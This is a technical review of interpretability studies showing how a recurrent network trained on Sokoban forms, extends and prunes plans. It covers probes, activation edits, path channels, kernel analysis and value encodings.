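The behavioural tests of 2019 could not show whether the DRC's activations contain plans. Two groups looked for them at about the same time. Bush and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, and Taufeeque and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, each trained a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban, decoded future moves from its memory, and then edited the memory to see whether the moves changed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both projects, but they used different networks, levels and editing methods.

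### What a probe can show

To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the network, record its activations $g$ in many situations and label each one with the fact they hope to find. The probe computes a score for every possible label $k$ and picks the label with the highest:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Training the probe adjusts only its weights $w_k$. If the probe then does well in new situations, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

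A good score can still be misleading if the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself. Researchers can keep the probe small and train a second one on the raw input to see how much of the score depends on the network's processing. As another safeguard, the probe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts all the moves of a plan at once, since a probe that predicted them one by one could infer later moves from earlier ones.

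The network may also hold information that it never uses. An agent in a long corridor has only one way to go, so a probe could predict its next ten moves from any activations that describe the corridor, even if the agent chooses each move separately. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models. In an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes found features that seemed to indicate which animal a language model would name, but editing those features produced the intended animal less than 10% of the time.

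Only an intervention on the activations can show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### Future moves on a map of the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a memory laid out like the board would store its plans square by square. They defined two labels for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". Because the labels depend on the agent's later moves, the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

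The smallest probe received the 32 memory values at a single square and had 160 weights. A larger one received the 3 × 3 patch around the square. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the five labels and weights the labels equally. The always-"never" probe would score below 0.2. The following scores are averages of their published figures for each label, and the ranges cover the network's three layers.

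| Input to the probe | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The single-square baseline is very weak, because one square of the raw board shows only a wall, a box, a target, the agent or some combination of these. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, but it still covers only a square and its immediate neighbours, whereas the memory at each square can contain information from the whole board. The gap shows that the network has gathered distant information and stored it at the relevant square in a simple form. The memory at one square is nearly sufficient, since the larger patch adds little.

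Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer of the memory at once. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. The network apparently stores something closer to arrows drawn on a map than to an ordered list of moves, and the agent's position determines which arrow applies next. The definition of Taufeeque and colleagues allows for this, because their simple model receives the future state as well as the activations.

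### How the arrows appear

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board and found that they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes grew over successive ticks, sometimes forwards from a box, sometimes backwards from a target, and often for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, in which two partial routes meet in the middle.

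Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first decoded route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and its target. A few ticks later, the route took the box the longer way round. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one route then switched to a free target. The network also formed routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, although on some of these boards it later erased them.

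The network does not always correct a bad route, and these examples do not show how often it does, because they come from handcrafted levels chosen to make the plans easy to see. When the researchers removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows moved to the new route in three of five examples and stayed on the old one in the other two. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

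For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with the agent's later moves. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, which shows that the decoded plan came to match those moves more closely. However, a network that settled on a bad plan and followed it would also score well.

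Levels with a trap provide better evidence that the plans themselves improve. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the first box onto its target, it earns a reward but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking time when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when they were 14 squares long.

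The decoded arrows make planning a more likely explanation for the delay that grows with distance, though the delay alone could just reflect the time information takes to travel. In the examples that Bush and colleagues drew, the agent's intended path extended backwards from the far box to the entrance of the corridor, and the arrows for the first box changed only after that.

### Steering the agent

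To edit the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights for the desired label to the memory at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long one until the agent or box moved in that direction. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

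| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their results varied greatly, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's path, so some random vectors must have worked on most levels and others on very few. The probe vectors were much more reliable, and the decoded arrows shifted to the long route along with the agent.

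Part of this result could have a different explanation. The agent never enters a wall, so every wall square in the probe's training data was labelled "never". The "never" vector may therefore partly mean "wall", in which case the edit would change the network's representation of the board rather than its plan. When the researchers left out the "never" edits and used only direction vectors, success fell sharply for the agent's path but much less for box routes. Direction vectors could not be mistaken for walls, so the box results are the stronger evidence, although their success rates are lower.

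Another set of edits helped the agent instead of misleading it. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. They then marked the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would enter, as if the path had already grown back that far. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent solved many of the levels without thinking steps, a result that random damage would be unlikely to produce.

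Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate plan probes gained more from the extra time. This correlation alone would be weak evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training, but it is what one would expect if the network uses the extra time to extend its plans.

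Bush suggests in his summary of the work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, that the memory acts as an implicit model of the environment, though he accepts that it does not capture the full dynamics. The probes support a limited version of this claim, as they show that the network predicts where boxes will go if the agent carries out its current plan. A model in the usual sense would also predict the results of moves outside the plan, which the probes did not test.

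### A harder test of the same idea

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for two billion steps, eight times as long, and tested it on the hard Boxoban levels. For each square, their probes used the outputs and memory of all three layers, 192 values in total. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming.

The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and the probe for agent directions reached 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in a game limited to 120 steps. This would be hard to explain if the agent chose each push only when it reached the box.

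Their method of editing moves the activations $h$ only as far as necessary. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction and $\alpha$ is a chosen score, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Suppose $h = (1, 0)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 13$. The current score is 3, so the edit changes $h$ to $(2.2, 1.6)$, which raises the score by 10 to 13. Adding $p$, as Bush and colleagues did, would give $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28. That method always raises the score by the same amount, however strongly the network already represented the direction. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

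Across 24,000 cases, edits to the box directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended 49.3% of the time. Edits to the agent's own directions worked only 7.1% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck, so they also calculated a best case, trying all three alternative directions for a box and counting a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The best-case success rate for boxes was 82.5%.

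The average success rate of 49.3% is safer to rely on than the best case. If three independent attempts each had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for agent directions, close to the measured best case of 20.7%. The network may well resist bad pushes, but these figures would be much the same if it did not.

### Why the two sets of results differ

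Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's path almost every time, while Taufeeque and colleagues rarely could. Their experiments required the network to do different things.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handcrafted, with one short and one long route | Standard hard levels |
| Edit | Add the probe's vector | Smallest change that reaches a set score |
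| Squares edited | The whole short route and the start of the long one | The current square of the box or agent |
| Success | Agent solves the level by the long route | Agent's action follows the edited direction |
| Agent directions | 90.1–98.8% | 7.1% |
| Box directions | 56.2–80.6% | 49.3% |

In the handcrafted levels, the alternative plan was always workable and the edits covered much of the route. In the hard levels, a random change of direction is often a mistake, and the rest of the memory still holds the original plan, which conflicts with the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes many of the failures. In a simple level with two equally good paths, their edits to the agent's directions did determine which one it took.

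The choice of label may also matter. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their agent probe as predicting the direction in which the agent leaves a square, whereas Bush and colleagues used the direction in which it enters. Bush and colleagues had also tried the direction of leaving, but found it harder to decode from a single square. An edit based on a less accurate probe is likely to be less effective.

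Both groups think the network plans the box routes first and derives the agent's path from them. This fits the hard-level results, because a network that recomputes the path from the box routes at every tick would soon overwrite an edit to the path alone. Edits to the box routes guide the agent, but the network recovers from them too. On a nearly empty board, the agent followed a detour for the four steps that Taufeeque and colleagues kept imposing it, then took a shorter route to the target as soon as they stopped.

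The results give stronger evidence that the network represents a plan than that it searches for one. The routes that grow in parallel usually belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan rather than competing alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes replace one another over time but found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once.

### Thinking time and pacing

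Taufeeque and colleagues used their box probe to examine the 4.7% gain from six thinking steps. During those steps, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. On these levels, without the extra time, it pushed its first box on to a target about four steps too early on average. In one of them, it cut a box off from its target by moving another box into the way, but with the extra time it placed the boxes in a workable order. The gain seems to come largely from delaying irreversible pushes until the plan covers their consequences.

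The trained agent sometimes creates this delay itself by walking in a small loop without touching a box, incurring a penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium validation levels. Most began in the first five steps of a level. Forcing six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the researchers instead replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In most of these cases, the agent evidently needed only the time and not the walking.

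The plans were also worse when cycles began. On the hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points outside them. The faster rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could choose to do nothing. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across networks. Agents waited more often when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to favour delaying, and the agent delays in whichever way is penalised least.

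Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, which may overstate the evidence. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for a probe that always predicts a cycle. The network may have no internal signal that it needs more time. Training could have produced the same behaviour by discouraging pushes while the plan is incomplete, so the agent would walk instead.

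### Larger boards

The DRC's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its final layers require a 10 × 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with probes that read the agent's next action at every square, and combined the readings into one choice. On medium levels, the modified agent chose the same action as the original network 77.9% of the time. They then tested it on puzzles from a public collection without retraining the convolutional layers.

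The agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original grid, 38 of 203 that were too large in one dimension and 64 of 484 that were too large in both. The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training boards, and one of them needed 128 thinking steps. Many of the collection's puzzles are difficult for people, which partly explains the low success rates.

A simpler test isolated the effect of distance by having the agent move boxes through a winding passage with no real choices. It solved these levels up to 15 × 15 squares and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. In the larger levels it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route. The network can extend a plan well beyond the distances it trained on, but a general path-finding algorithm would not fail at 16 × 16. Taufeeque and others next analysed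 the network's weights, which offer a way to find out why.

### Plans without recurrence

Results from other networks suggest that recurrence is not the source of planning, even though the DRC's plans grow over ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on a ResNet, which has no recurrence. The probe's F1 score was 84.5% on medium levels, and it predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The plan developed from layer to layer and, as one would expect without a memory, did not improve as the level went on. No single layer gave an F1 score above 64%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

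Bush and colleagues studied a deeper ResNet, with 24 blocks, and also edited its activations. Probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network computes the box routes before the agent's path. Yet the edits worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. Bush and colleagues propose that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it in later ones. An early edit may also work because it resembles a change to the board, which every later block then takes into account when planning.

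Less capable recurrent networks had weaker plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1) had a box-probe F1 score of 72.3% and predicted distant moves less well than the larger network, but it still paced and still benefited from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues found decodable plans in a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1), and could steer both. The DRC(1,9)'s plans became more accurate during five thinking steps, but evidently seldom by enough to change the result, since it solved only 0.8% more medium levels, compared with 5.3% more for the DRC(9,1).

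### Other games and later checks

The evidence outside Sokoban is thinner. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the agent, and found little sign of the entry directions that probes had decoded well in Sokoban. Probes did better when they predicted only the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led towards a nearby pill or an edible ghost and changed frequently, which makes sense because the ghosts move. But the scores were fairly low and they reported no interventions, so these results show at most that the activations contain information about the agent's near future.

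Probes of language models need different labels from those used in Sokoban, because text has no board on which to mark a route. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations. On general text, accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than a guess based on token frequency. In Sokoban, a probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead. This contrast suggests that not every trained network contains long plans.

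Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, their reports recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings. They did best on the probing results and less well on the interventions, and they missed the bidirectional growth of plans altogether.

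The paper may have been in the language models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, so memorization probably explains little of the result. Stephen Chung worked on both papers, and the agents examined a network that the researchers supplied. The exercise therefore checks the analysis more than it tests whether other networks plan in the same way.

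## How the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan, 2025 to 2026

A probe can read a plan from a network's activations, but it does not show how the network built that plan. Mohammad Taufeeque and three colleagues looked for the answer in the weights of the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque had trained and probed with colleagues in 2024. They released their account, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in 2025 and have since revised it.

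In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues give the network's size as 1.28 million parameters, about 1% of the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. About 0.8 million of these are in the final layers, which turn a finished plan into a move, so fewer than half a million are used for the planning itself.

### Path channels

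Each of the three memory layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by what they seemed to mark. Twenty channels each mark future box pushes in one direction. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Ten channels do the same for the agent's moves, and 29 mix several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent on the current board, eight indicate the agent's next move, and 21 have no label.

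Many channels store their map offset by a square or two, and some mark a push with a negative rather than a positive number. To check the labels, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted each channel from the current board and the agent's later moves, allowing for these shifts. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% when the regression used only the current board. For the channels that mark the agent's moves, the figures were 51% and 13%. The labels therefore capture information about the future but leave much of the activation unexplained, partly because the regression used yes-or-no features, which cannot represent a route that is still gaining strength.

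The network uses different channels for different time ranges, so it can represent two different pushes from the same square. For example, the agent might push box A right from a square three steps from now, and push box B down from the same square 20 steps later. A map with one arrow per square could not represent both pushes. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels cover roughly 10 to 50 steps. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

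In this example, a short-term right channel marks A's push and a long-term down channel marks B's. Until A moves, the short-term right channel keeps the short-term down channel inactive at that square. Once A has moved, the inhibition ends and B's push passes from the long-term down channel to the short-term one. This handover is visible in activations averaged over squares where a push right came before a push down.

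### Starting and extending a route

In this version of the game, each square of the board is a single coloured pixel. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so the researchers could merge its kernels with those of the memory layers and see how the image directly affects each channel. The merged kernels for the box channels respond to boxes and targets a few squares away. In a box-right channel, a box activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left. The network therefore starts with short pieces of route leading away from boxes and towards targets.

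Plan-extension kernels, which connect the path channels to one another, then lengthen these pieces. A straight kernel copies an activation to an adjacent square and keeps the direction it represents. The forward version copies a "right" activation one square to the right, and the backward version copies it one square to the left. The table below shows a simplified example with a box and a target in a seven-square corridor.

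| Box-right channel | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | → | | | | → | |
| First extension | → | → | → | | → | → | |
| Second extension | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two pieces meet at square 4. The forward kernel also copies the activation from square 6 to the target's square, which would mean pushing the box past the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this by subtracting from the activation there. Similar subtractions stop the route from spreading behind the box or into walls.

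Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. After a box moves right, it could next go up or down, so a turn kernel takes an activation in a right channel and adds a weaker one to an up or down channel at the box's new square. Straight kernels have larger weights than turn kernels, so a route continues in a straight line until something blocks it.

This matches the growth from both ends that Bush and colleagues saw with their probes. However, when the researchers plotted all the kernels that link one box-down channel to another, many showed the expected pattern but most did not.

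The network has several channels for each direction, which probably helps routes grow quickly. A 3 × 3 kernel can move an activation only one square, but a route that passes through channels in successive layers can advance several squares in a single tick.

### Walls and failed routes

The researchers found that they could leave out part of the ConvLSTM when explaining the plan. When they replaced the memory $c$ carried over from the previous move with its average, performance fell by 21%. Replacing the forget gate with its average lowered it by 3%. Doing the same to the proposed content, the input gate, the output gate or the output $h$ left the network unable to solve any levels. To a fair approximation, then, each tick computes

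$$h \approx o \odot \tanh\left(\mu + i \odot \tanh(u)\right)$$

where $u$ is the proposed content, $i$ is the input gate, $o$ is the output gate and $\mu$ is a constant that stands for the average memory. The plan lasts from tick to tick mainly because the kernels keep copying it from the old output into the new one.

The output gate in this network ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose $\mu = 0$ and both the input gate and $\tanh(u)$ are 0.9. On an open square with an output gate of 0.9, the activation is $0.9 \times \tanh(0.81) \approx 0.60$. On a wall square, the output gate may be −0.9, which gives −0.60. The extension kernels copy negative activations just as they copy positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall starts to disappear from its far end.

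The researchers followed this process on a 20 × 20 board with a fork in the route. The slides give the step and tick for each stage, both counted from 0:

- **Step 1, tick 0.** This is the network's fourth tick. Pieces of route already extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target. The piece that started at the target grows backwards, so where it moves up the board it marks pushes down.
- **The fork.** The backward piece reaches a square where it could continue up or turn left. The straight kernel activates the box-down channel strongly, and the turn kernel activates the box-right channel weakly. The stronger activation wins and the route continues up. At the next wall it turns into the box-right channel.
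- **Step 5, tick 1.** The route has run into a second wall. The output gate is strongly negative there, and negative activation begins to travel back along the route. When its effect reaches the fork, it weakens the box-down activation, and the box-right activation that it had suppressed grows.
- **Step 9, tick 1.** Twelve ticks later, a route through the other branch has joined the piece that started at the box.

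To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The route no longer retreated, and by step 9 the network had drawn it straight through the wall.

They then made the same edit in transitions from 512 levels where part of a route lost more than half its activation in one step and the activation at a neighbouring square had been negative just before. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activations in those channels also help the agent choose between directions and avoid trapping boxes. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

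A textbook depth-first search keeps a list of untried branches. The DRC does not need one in this example, because the turn kernel keeps activating the other branch at the fork and only the stronger activation suppresses it. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project from the same line of research, found a simpler version of this pruning. Its network fills each dead end of a maze with negative values, working back to the nearest junction. If every branch explored so far is negative, it fills the junction too and continues. This method always works in a maze without loops, but it is not guaranteed to work in Sokoban.

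### Competition between directions

Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, partly through the input gate. In the earlier numerical example, a strong activation for another direction might reduce the input gate from 0.9 to 0.05, which would lower the activation from 0.60 to about 0.04. The weaker channel then inhibits the stronger one less, so a small initial lead quickly becomes decisive. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so they can keep a later push from the same square.

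The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down first or right first. At the start, both routes had similar activations. Over steps 1 and 2, the box-down channel became more active than the other route, which faded. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The level shows that the network can briefly hold alternative routes for one box before keeping only one. This is compatible with the 2024 work of Taufeeque and colleagues, who found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once, because the alternatives here concern a single box.

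Another level had two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The researchers wrote both into the network's starting activations, leaving out two squares of each. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one, because the straight kernels gave a stronger activation at that route's missing squares. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

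The network therefore appears to keep whichever route connects first or more strongly, rather than compare the lengths of finished routes. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, because each convolution extends a route by one square and a short route needs fewer extensions. The researchers had to write in partial routes to distinguish the two explanations, and they report this test for only one layout.

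### From routes to moves

To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it and move down. One kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts it up by one square, which marks the agent's move for each push. The agent channels have their own straight extension kernels, which fill in the agent's walk to the box. These routes stop at the agent's square and at boxes.

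Most of the agent's route concerns later moves, so the network has to pick out the next move. Four channels, one for each direction, do this by combining the route with a signal that marks the agent's current square. The correct channel becomes strongly active at that square on the second of the three ticks. Four more channels then use the pool-and-inject shortcut to spread the result across the board, and the final layers read the action from them on the third tick.

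After the move, the new picture shows the agent or box in a different place. Encoder kernels respond to the new position by cancelling the part of the route that the agent has just completed, so the network can remove old moves from the plan without counting steps.

### Removing memory and editing channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should perform worse when those channels cannot carry information from one move to the next. The researchers removed this memory from groups of channels, leaving only what the network could compute within a single step, and tested the agent on medium levels.

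| Channels that lost their memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Removing memory from 37 randomly selected path channels did about four times as much harm as removing it from the 37 other channels, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

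The channels in the last group may still be important despite their small effect. They include the channels that mark the current board and the next move, which the network can recompute at every step. The test measures where useful memory is, the information needed to locate a plan that develops over several moves. The network also kept part of its ability without memory in the path channels, presumably because it can rebuild a short plan in three ticks.

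The researchers next edited individual channels to change the agent's behaviour. Edits to the box channels had the intended effect in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the agent channels in 53.2%. In 2024, probe-based edits to the same network had succeeded in 49.3% and 7.1% of cases, respectively. The two sets of tests may differ in other ways, so the gain cannot all be credited to better labels, but a large improvement would be expected if the path channels are closer to the units the network uses.

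Box edits again worked better than agent edits, perhaps because the kernels copy box pushes into the agent channels and can restore the original move after an edit. Edits to the channels that pick out the next move worked very reliably, which is less surprising because those channels are so close to the final choice.

### Larger boards

The kernels also explain why the agent failed in winding passages on boards 16 × 16 or larger, however much thinking time it had. The activation weakens each time a kernel extends a route, and on a 40 × 40 board, routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes rarely need to run much further without meeting another piece.

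Using a technique called weight steering, the researchers multiplied the kernels that read the previous hidden states by 1.2 and left the other weights unchanged. The agent could then solve the winding levels on boards of up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork. Before the change, it had solved that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

A calculation shows why such a small change can matter. If each extension kept 80% of the activation, only 11% would remain after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the share kept to 96%, so 66% would remain. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the activation would grow with each square. The real network is not linear, but it also became unstable with a factor of 1.4. On the 40 × 40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed rapidly and apparently at random.

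This experiment is strong evidence for the account because the researchers used their understanding of the weights to repair a specific failure. Even after the repair, the activations fade again on much larger boards. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well than multiplying all the kernels that read the hidden state, so other channels probably help to maintain the plan.

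### Fragments of a transition model

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model. They encode where a move leads, because an activation for "right" affects the square to the right. Together with the negative signals at walls, they also encode which moves are impossible. The link from box channels to agent channels encodes the rule that the agent must stand behind a box to push it.

The network applies these rules both to the moves the agent makes and to routes it later abandons. The earlier probes could not establish this because the researchers had trained them only on moves the agent eventually took. In the level with the fork, the kernels extended the failed branch square by square until the wall stopped it, although no box ever went there.

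The channels for boxes and targets describe the current board, and the path channels mark the plan's pushes on top of it. A full model of Sokoban would also predict the whole board after each push, but the researchers found no sequence of complete imagined boards.

The difference matters when boxes interact. Suppose the agent pushes one box into a corridor that another box needs later. If a program simulated the board after that push, the simulated board would show the blocked corridor. The DRC has to detect the conflict in some other way, perhaps by letting one route inhibit another. Bush and colleagues saw it correct such conflicts in some levels, but the extension kernels alone do not explain how.

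The researchers also make the larger claims that the path activations work like action values and that the network is a learned optimiser, but the evidence for the kernels does not depend on them.

### What remains unexplained

The account covers only part of the network. It leaves 21 channels unlabelled, more than a fifth of the total, though these seem to be of little use to the network. The researchers cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, apparently to save walking. Small changes to the board, such as moving the agent one square or altering an obstacle's shape, can also change the agent's chosen route for no obvious reason.

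The researchers analysed the weights of only one trained network. They cannot prove that every DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a model learns the same method, but they are fairly confident of it, because networks that different groups trained independently perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond the DRC. Its board-shaped memory makes it natural to store a route on a map and extend it one square at a time, but a transformer or a network with a flat memory might learn a different method. The findings also come only from Sokoban.

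In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained a related architecture on Sokoban, using ConvLSTM agents that run through their layers only once per move, and used probes to read each agent's future path. A four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and performed almost equally well. This is some evidence that each layer can extend a route by about one square, since a shallower network would then need more moves to finish the same plan. But the researchers did not examine the kernels, so their agents may build plans by other means.

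## What value encodings reveal about internal search

The DRC's kernels extend routes, cut them back at walls and let routes for the same box compete. Taufeeque and colleagues count this as search only if the network selects the plan with the highest value, so they looked for values in its activations. They found values easily, but most kinds of value would be there whether or not the network searched.

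### What each kind of value would show

An actor-critic network computes a value for the current state because its training requires one, even if the network reacts to each image without lookahead. In the DRC, the critic's output feeds into nothing else. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's moves, so the critic's output cannot select a plan.

Even in an agent that searches, the value of the current state reveals little about the search. MuZero's prediction function computes a value for the root of the tree before the search begins, and that value would be the same without the search.

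Values of states that the agent has not reached would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a network represents the board after a push to the left, with a value of 2, and the board after a push to the right, with a value of 5. The agent pushes right. If a researcher raises the 2 to 6 and the agent pushes left instead, the network has compared predicted outcomes. It must also have a transition model to produce the two predicted boards and link each to a move.

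Values encoded for imagined states are evidence of internal search only if those states belong to alternative futures, which the Predictron's did not. The values also have to affect behaviour, since a probe could read plausible values from a network that never used them.

Action values are harder to interpret. In a maze of 16 squares, an agent could store 64 action values in a table, four per square, and act perfectly without predicting anything. Sokoban has far too many positions for a table, so accurate action values on new levels would rule out memorisation. But they would not show that the network searches, because it could estimate values using learned rules, such as "a box in an empty corner is lost", without working out what follows a move.

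Editing an imagined next state can test whether a network computes action values by looking ahead or has memorised them. If it computes $q(s,a) = r + \gamma v(s')$ at decision time, raising $v(s')$ by 1 should raise that action's value by $\gamma$, or 0.97 in the DRC, and leave the other actions' values unchanged, whereas a memorised value would not change at all. Changing the real board cannot distinguish the two, because any method that takes the board as input will respond to a new wall.

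### The value probes

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the DRC's memory. They used three kinds of input, and the ranges below cover the network's three layers.

| Input to the probe | Numbers in the input | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, whole board | 6,400 | 97.7–99.7% |
| One layer, averaged over the board | 64 | 95.2–99.5% |
| One layer, single square | 64 | 41.0–79.2% |

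Averaging over the board removes all information about where things are but hardly affects the result, so the probe must depend on an amount rather than a layout. Taufeeque and colleagues think it indirectly counts the squares that the agent will still step on. If a path channel is close to 1 on each square of the planned route and close to 0 elsewhere, its average over the 100-square board is about 0.2 for a route of 20 squares and about 0.1 for a route of 10.

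A count is nearly enough to determine the value because the rewards in Sokoban are so regular. With one box left and $n$ steps to go, the agent will receive 11 points at the end (1 for the box and 10 for the level) and lose 0.1 at every step:

$$v = 11\gamma^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value is about 7.5 when ten steps remain and 2.6 when 30 remain. The number of squares only approximates the number of steps, because the agent can cross a square twice.

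*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* suggests that the critic itself probably works by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network makes the plan first and derives the value from it, whereas in a search guided by values, the values determine the plan. Both papers present the counting explanation as likely, not established. One could test it by erasing part of a decoded route and checking whether the critic's output rises by the amount the formula predicts.

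Only the single-square probes might have revealed a separate value for each plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the probes' outputs by eye and found no such pattern. A probe on one square predicts the critic's output surprisingly well, possibly just because the pool-and-inject shortcut gives every square a summary of the whole board.

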